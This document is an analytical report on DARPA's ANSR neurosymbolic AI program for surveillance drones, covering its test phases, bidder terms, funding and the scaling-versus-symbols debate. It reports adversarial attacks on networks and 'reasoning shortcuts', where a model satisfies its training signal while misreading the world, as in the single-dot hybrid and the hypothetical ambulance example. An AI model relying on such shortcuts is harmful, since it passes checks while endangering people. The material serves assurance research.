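The 5% limit applied to what DARPA called "semantic variations," such as different types of vehicle or people who move in new ways. The limit means little on its own because it doesn't depend on how accurate the system was to begin with. A system whose accuracy dropped from 20% to 19.5% would pass, having lost only 2.5% of its performance, while a far more useful system that dropped from 96% to 90% would fail.

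The difficulty also depends on how much the testers change. A 5% limit would be very hard to meet if they replaced most of the vehicles with unfamiliar ones, and easy if they repainted a few cars.

### The three phases

DARPA planned phases of 18, 15 and 15 months, the same lengths as in Assured Autonomy. Counting from the budgeting start date of January 5, 2023, Phase 1 would end in early July 2024, Phase 2 in early October 2025 and Phase 3 in early January 2027. (The travel instructions give the dates of the three phases as 2022–2026, which does not quite match.)

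In Phase 1, teams would test parts of the mission separately in simulation and gaming environments. DARPA called these tests "threads", and each assumed that some other part of the problem was already solved.

| Thread | What the system has to do | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make safe and assured decisions about where to fly | Perfect perception |
| 2 | Recognize activities and understand the situation | A human guides the aircraft safely |
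| 3 | Build the COP and draw insights from it | Perfect perception, and a human guides the aircraft safely |

Testing the parts separately makes sense early on, because it is then easier to trace a failure to one component. But it also removes much of the difficulty. Boeing's TaxiNet would have looked excellent in thread 1, because all its faults were in perception.

The program's simulator also made the tests easier. In the version Keno and colleagues describe, the flight paths for perception tests always brought the targets into view, and the maneuver tests revealed a target's true location once a camera could see it. Good results in Phase 1 would therefore be necessary for the full mission but would not show that a complete system worked.

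Phase 2 would join the threads into a complete mission, in which the aircraft would choose where to fly based on what it had already seen. Errors can compound in such a system. If the aircraft gets a usable view of 90% of the vehicles, identifies 90% of those, and puts 90% of the identified ones in the right place on the map, the COP correctly shows only about 73% of the vehicles. But a complete system can also correct errors, for example by circling back for a second look at a car after an uncertain identification. Testing the threads separately could not show which effect was larger.

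In Phase 3, the aircraft would carry out the whole mission in live exercises at military facilities. DARPA planned to add after-action reviews and soldiers' feedback to the measurements from the earlier phases. The demonstrations would involve real weather, cameras and people only in this phase, the last 15 months of the program, so a team whose methods worked only in simulation might not find out sooner.

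### Terms for bidders

DARPA posted the announcement on June 1, 2022, and briefed registered bidders on Zoom for three hours the same day. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) Proposers Day* (2022) lists the meeting as closed to the press and the public. Abstracts were due on June 13, questions on June 24 and full proposals on July 26. DARPA strongly encouraged abstracts but did not require them. Proposals could be up to 25 pages long, or 30 if they combined TA1 and TA2.

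DARPA would accept late proposals until November 28, 180 days after it posted the announcement, but warned that it was much less likely to have money for them. It ranked technical merit first among its criteria, followed by relevance to its mission and realistic costs. It did not commit to a total budget and said the amount would depend on the quality of the proposals and the funds available.

DARPA posted a second version of the listing on Grants.gov on June 3 but did not describe the changes there. The original text limited abstracts to "a maximum of # pages," with the number never filled in.

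DARPA strongly encouraged bidders to make their work open source. It wanted an open architecture that would let later users substitute other kinds of symbolic representation or data. Teams had to deliver their source code and document its assumptions and limitations. DARPA also wanted, at a minimum, the right to use the noncommercial software and technical data for government purposes.

Defense Department policy is to restrict publication of fundamental research, which includes much university work, as little as possible. But DARPA expected that some teams would need its permission before publishing anything about the program, because their work might reveal how well a military system performs. Papers about algorithms were therefore likely to be easier to publish than figures on how the complete aircraft performed in the live exercises.

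## Where the rationale is disputed, and the evidence

### Whether scale removes the limits of learning

One of DARPA's reasons for starting ANSR was that data-driven learning has "unsustainable computational and data needs," as MeriTalk reported at the time. Companies kept building larger models, and the models kept improving. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

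*Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), the best-known defense of ANSR's approach, appeared before those results. It argues that large models pick up statistical patterns instead of learning to reason, and that scaling alone may never produce rigorous reasoning. Belle and Marcus make a similar case in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. The tests that Velasquez and colleagues cite as evidence date from 2023 and 2024, and the recent results in mathematics have largely made them out of date.

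The article comes from people close to the program. Alvaro Velasquez was running ANSR by September 2023, and his co-authors include Neema and Gautam Vallabha of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which evaluates ANSR's technology. They cite ANSR as an example of public investment but cite no results from it. Their position is milder than the title, since they call scaling and symbolic knowledge complementary.

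Scale alone does not explain the progress in mathematics either. According to *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), developers use theorem provers and proof checkers both to train the leading models and to extend what they can do after training.

Large models are still much less reliable at visual perception, which matters more for a surveillance drone. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into sets of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to get every variant in a set right on repeated runs, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time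 reduced them much less than it reduced errors on text.

These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues used an original question only if at least one of five models failed it. Supporters of scale can also point out that consistency ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% across twelve of the models, so better models may close the gap.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another visual benchmark, sorts 8,573 failures by cause. Perception accounted for 53%, and 41% came from misjudging things a picture implies without showing, such as somebody's intent. Only 5% were failures of abstract reasoning. These results are a problem for both sides, because scale has not fixed perception, and a symbolic reasoner that receives the wrong facts will also reach the wrong conclusion. A hybrid would have to use its knowledge to correct the network's perceptual errors,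 as 3DP3 did with household objects. Comparing different models' answers might not catch the mistakes, because models that failed the same task usually failed for the same reason.

Progress in vision is also uneven. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16% of items on all three runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but scored below an older model on color perception.

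By Waymo's count, its driverless taxis drove more than 270 million miles through June 2026 with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse. However, Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three of the taxis drove into a construction closure on a California freeway on November 5. Another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May.

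The crash record is strong evidence that a system relying heavily on learning can be safer, on average, than human drivers. The construction closures look more like the problem DARPA described, in which a system fails when its surroundings change and a repair does not remove the fault. A written rule against entering closed lanes would have helped only if the cars recognized that the lanes were closed.

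Neither piece of evidence isolates the effect of learning. Remote staff can help Waymo cars that run into trouble, and Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that the software and vehicles change too often for firm conclusions. The 270 million miles are also only about a fortieth of the 11 billion that Neema had said traditional testing would require, and they cover many versions of the system.

DARPA's separate point about scarce data and computing power in the field still holds. Waymo can learn from the more than half a million rides it gives each week, but a drone over an unfamiliar city has no such supply of data. Deng and Li (2025), in *How large language models need symbolism*, also argue that scaling works only where data are abundant, though they do not think scaling has reached its limit.

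Velasquez and colleagues give a good example from off-road driving, a system called PhysORD that predicts a vehicle's motion by combining small networks with the equations of conservation laws. It matched the best existing method with 1% of the training data, 0.1% of the training time and 96.9% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). With more training, it did 46% better. They also describe the larger models as a hundred times its size, but 96.9% fewer parameters would make them only about 32 times its size, which is still a large gain. Vehicle motion is a favorable case, though, because physicists already know the equations. There are no known equations for distinguishing a fighter from a civilian shopper.

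A fair test would give a hybrid and a large pretrained model the same onboard computer and the same few labeled pictures, then fly both over a city that neither was trained on. If the pretrained model did as well after engineers shrank it to fit, the argument that hybrids are needed because labeled data and onboard computing are scarce would be much weaker.

### Symbols inside the model or checks around it

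In a newer program, CLARA, DARPA has repeated its case for building reasoning into models. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, a February 2026 briefing for bidders, program manager Benjamin Grosof (2026) rated machine learning weak on assurance and wrote that "tacking on" specialized reasoning components was not enough. He wanted rules to be inside the model, and one of his examples was a targeting system's rule against firing too close to a school bus.

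DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that tacked-on reasoning often means a model sends requests to a separate reasoning program. CLARA instead seeks models whose training and conclusions are based on logic, and large language models are eligible. Each team can receive up to $2 million over two years, and the team's system must be fully verifiable and make no more errors than the best existing one.

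CLARA shows that DARPA still holds this view, but is not independent evidence that the view is correct. Grosof also defined assurance as verifiability with strong explainability, achieved through proofs in logic. By that definition, a network surrounded by monitors would rate poorly even if it never caused an accident.

External checks clearly work in mathematics. The proof checker Lean accepts a language model's proof only if every step is valid, so it does not matter how the model found it. This works because somebody has already written the theorem in symbols. The school bus rule, by contrast, depends on a camera recognizing a bus, and if the camera misses it, the rule fails whether it is inside the model or outside. Marra and colleagues similarly note that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception.

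They also identify a weakness in some ways of building rules in. If developers enforce a rule only by penalizing violations during training, the model may still break it later. A shield gives a guarantee relative to a written specification. Building a rule in can therefore provide less assurance than an outside check, unless the rule stays active while the system is in use.

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, measured what one kind of hybrid gains over an ordinary network. They worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, neither of which DARPA chose for ANSR. In each task, both versions processed pictures or sound with the same type of network. Further network layers then produced the answer in the ordinary version, while the hybrid used a hand-written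 program built with a software library called Scallop.

One example task is adding five handwritten digits. The hybrid's network estimates how likely each picture is to show a 0, a 1 and so on, and the program adds up the digits in the most likely combinations. During training, Scallop calculates how the network's estimates should change to make the correct total more likely. The ordinary network is trained on the same pictures and totals but must also learn addition.

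Richards and colleagues then attacked both versions with small changes to the input. The table shows the most accurate hybrid for each task. Accuracy under attack is calculated from each version's accuracy before the attack and the share of it that the attack removed. The attacks differed in strength between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Task | Network | Hybrid | Network under attack | Hybrid under attack |
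|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | 28.3% | 96.8% | under 1% | 86% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.5% | 67% | 92% |
| Classify photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 71.5% | 2% | 2% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 85.0% | 35% | 18% |
| Decide whether a path joins two dots | 72.6% | 73.4% | 21% | 1% |
| Recognize spoken words | 86.2% | 87.7% | 29% | 13% |

The hybrid did much better when the researchers could write down the exact operation. In a version with three digits, it reached 91.7% accuracy with only 5% of the training data, while the network reached 17.8%. For photographs, the hybrid had to rely on background facts, such as that planes and ships are both means of transport. With 5% of the data, it scored 30.1%, against 41.1% for the network. An ANSR mission includes both types of problem. Keeping a safe distance from a wall is closer to the arithmetic,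 and recognizing what a person is carrying is closer to the photographs.

In the path task, the two versions were about equally accurate. The hybrid was supposed to find the dots and the connections between them, but when Richards and colleagues plotted its symbols, they found that it switched a single dot on or off to signal its answer, regardless of where the real dots were. They could detect this only because the hybrid had symbols to plot. An ordinary network might use a similar shortcut without anyone noticing.

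Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and Marra and colleagues describe a more dangerous example. A car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians, and its training data record only whether it should have stopped. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights will get every answer right. If engineers reuse that network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the ambulance could drive into people while obeying every rule as written.

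A proof about the ambulance's rules would not reveal the error, because the error is in what the symbols mean. Developers can reduce the risk by labeling the intermediate concepts, so that the network learns directly what a pedestrian is. But labeling takes money and time, and needing less labeled data was one reason for using a hybrid. People who understand the concepts can also correct them when they see a mistake.

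The amount of computation required is another obstacle to building reasoning in. Suppose a system has to calculate the probability of every combination of 600 yes-or-no statements about a scene. In general, that takes 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, more than any computer could store. Grosof's slides show that if the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 numbers are enough. Real scenes may not divide so neatly (the vehicles in a convoy move together, for example), and DARPA expects learning the right structure to be one of CLARA's technical challenges. Approximate methods can also reduce the computation, but developers then have to check how good the approximation is.

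Richards and colleagues compared hybrids with unprotected networks, so their study cannot show whether a hybrid performs better than a monitored network. To find out, engineers would need to fly the same vehicle on the same missions, first with an ordinary network, a monitor and a fallback, and then with a hybrid, and count the safety violations and completed missions for each. The simulated tests of Revel came close to this, but Revel kept an external shield. The best design may well combine a hybrid with external protection.

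### Whether ANSR has tested its own hypothesis

DARPA announced the teams on September 25, 2023. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names ten organizations.

| Work | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Algorithms and architectures | Carnegie Mellon University; Collins Aerospace; Monash University; SRI International; University of California, Berkeley; University of California, Los Angeles; University of Central Florida; Vanderbilt University |
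| Assurance | Collins Aerospace; SRI International; University of California, Berkeley; Vanderbilt University |
| Use cases and mission applications | Systems & Technology Research |
| Testing and evaluation | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

Four organizations appear under assurance, although DARPA planned at most two awards there. It may still have kept to that limit, because several organizations can share an award. It matters more for the test of the hypothesis that all four also develop algorithms, because some may be making the safety case for their own designs. That would leave APL as the main independent check.

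The program is small. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War*, citing the budget book that DARPA published in June 2025, lists funding of $9.6 million in fiscal 2023, $14 million in 2024 and $19 million in 2025, with $4 million requested for 2026. The total is about $47 million, roughly a quarter of the $191 million that Velasquez and colleagues cite as the estimated cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra. Forecast International attributes the drop in 2026 to a budget reorganization and, probably, to the program nearing completion.

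SRI's share is $5.4 million, according to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. SRI is developing TrinityNS, which combines logic programming with generative AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that companies train on huge amounts of data. ANSR is therefore using models produced by the scaling that DARPA called unsustainable. This is a sensible engineering choice, since the models already exist, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test because a good result could come mostly from the foundation model rather than the logic.

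The evaluation contract suggests that the program started later than DARPA had told bidders to expect. HigherGov's *HR001122D0001-HR001123F0015* shows that APL's order began on April 1, 2023, and is worth up to $5.5 million. As of February 2025, the order was due to end in March 2026, with a possible extension to March 31, 2027. The three planned phases total 48 months, the same length as the order with its extension. If the phases followed those dates, Phase 3 began in January 2026 and the live exercises could still be under way.

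As of early December 2026, no results from any phase and no accounts of a live exercise appear to be public. Researchers have published papers on individual parts, such as the simulator and the NEUSIS system, but these do not show whether a complete aircraft met DARPA's targets. DARPA had warned that some teams would need its permission to publish, so the lack of public results is not a sign of failure.

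A successful live exercise would show that one aircraft could do the mission, but it would not confirm the hypothesis by itself, because the aircraft might have succeeded thanks to a good foundation model. APL would also need to fly the same missions with the symbolic part switched off, and again with an ordinary network given a map as input. It would need to report how often each version misidentified someone, came too close to a wall, or handed control to its fallback.
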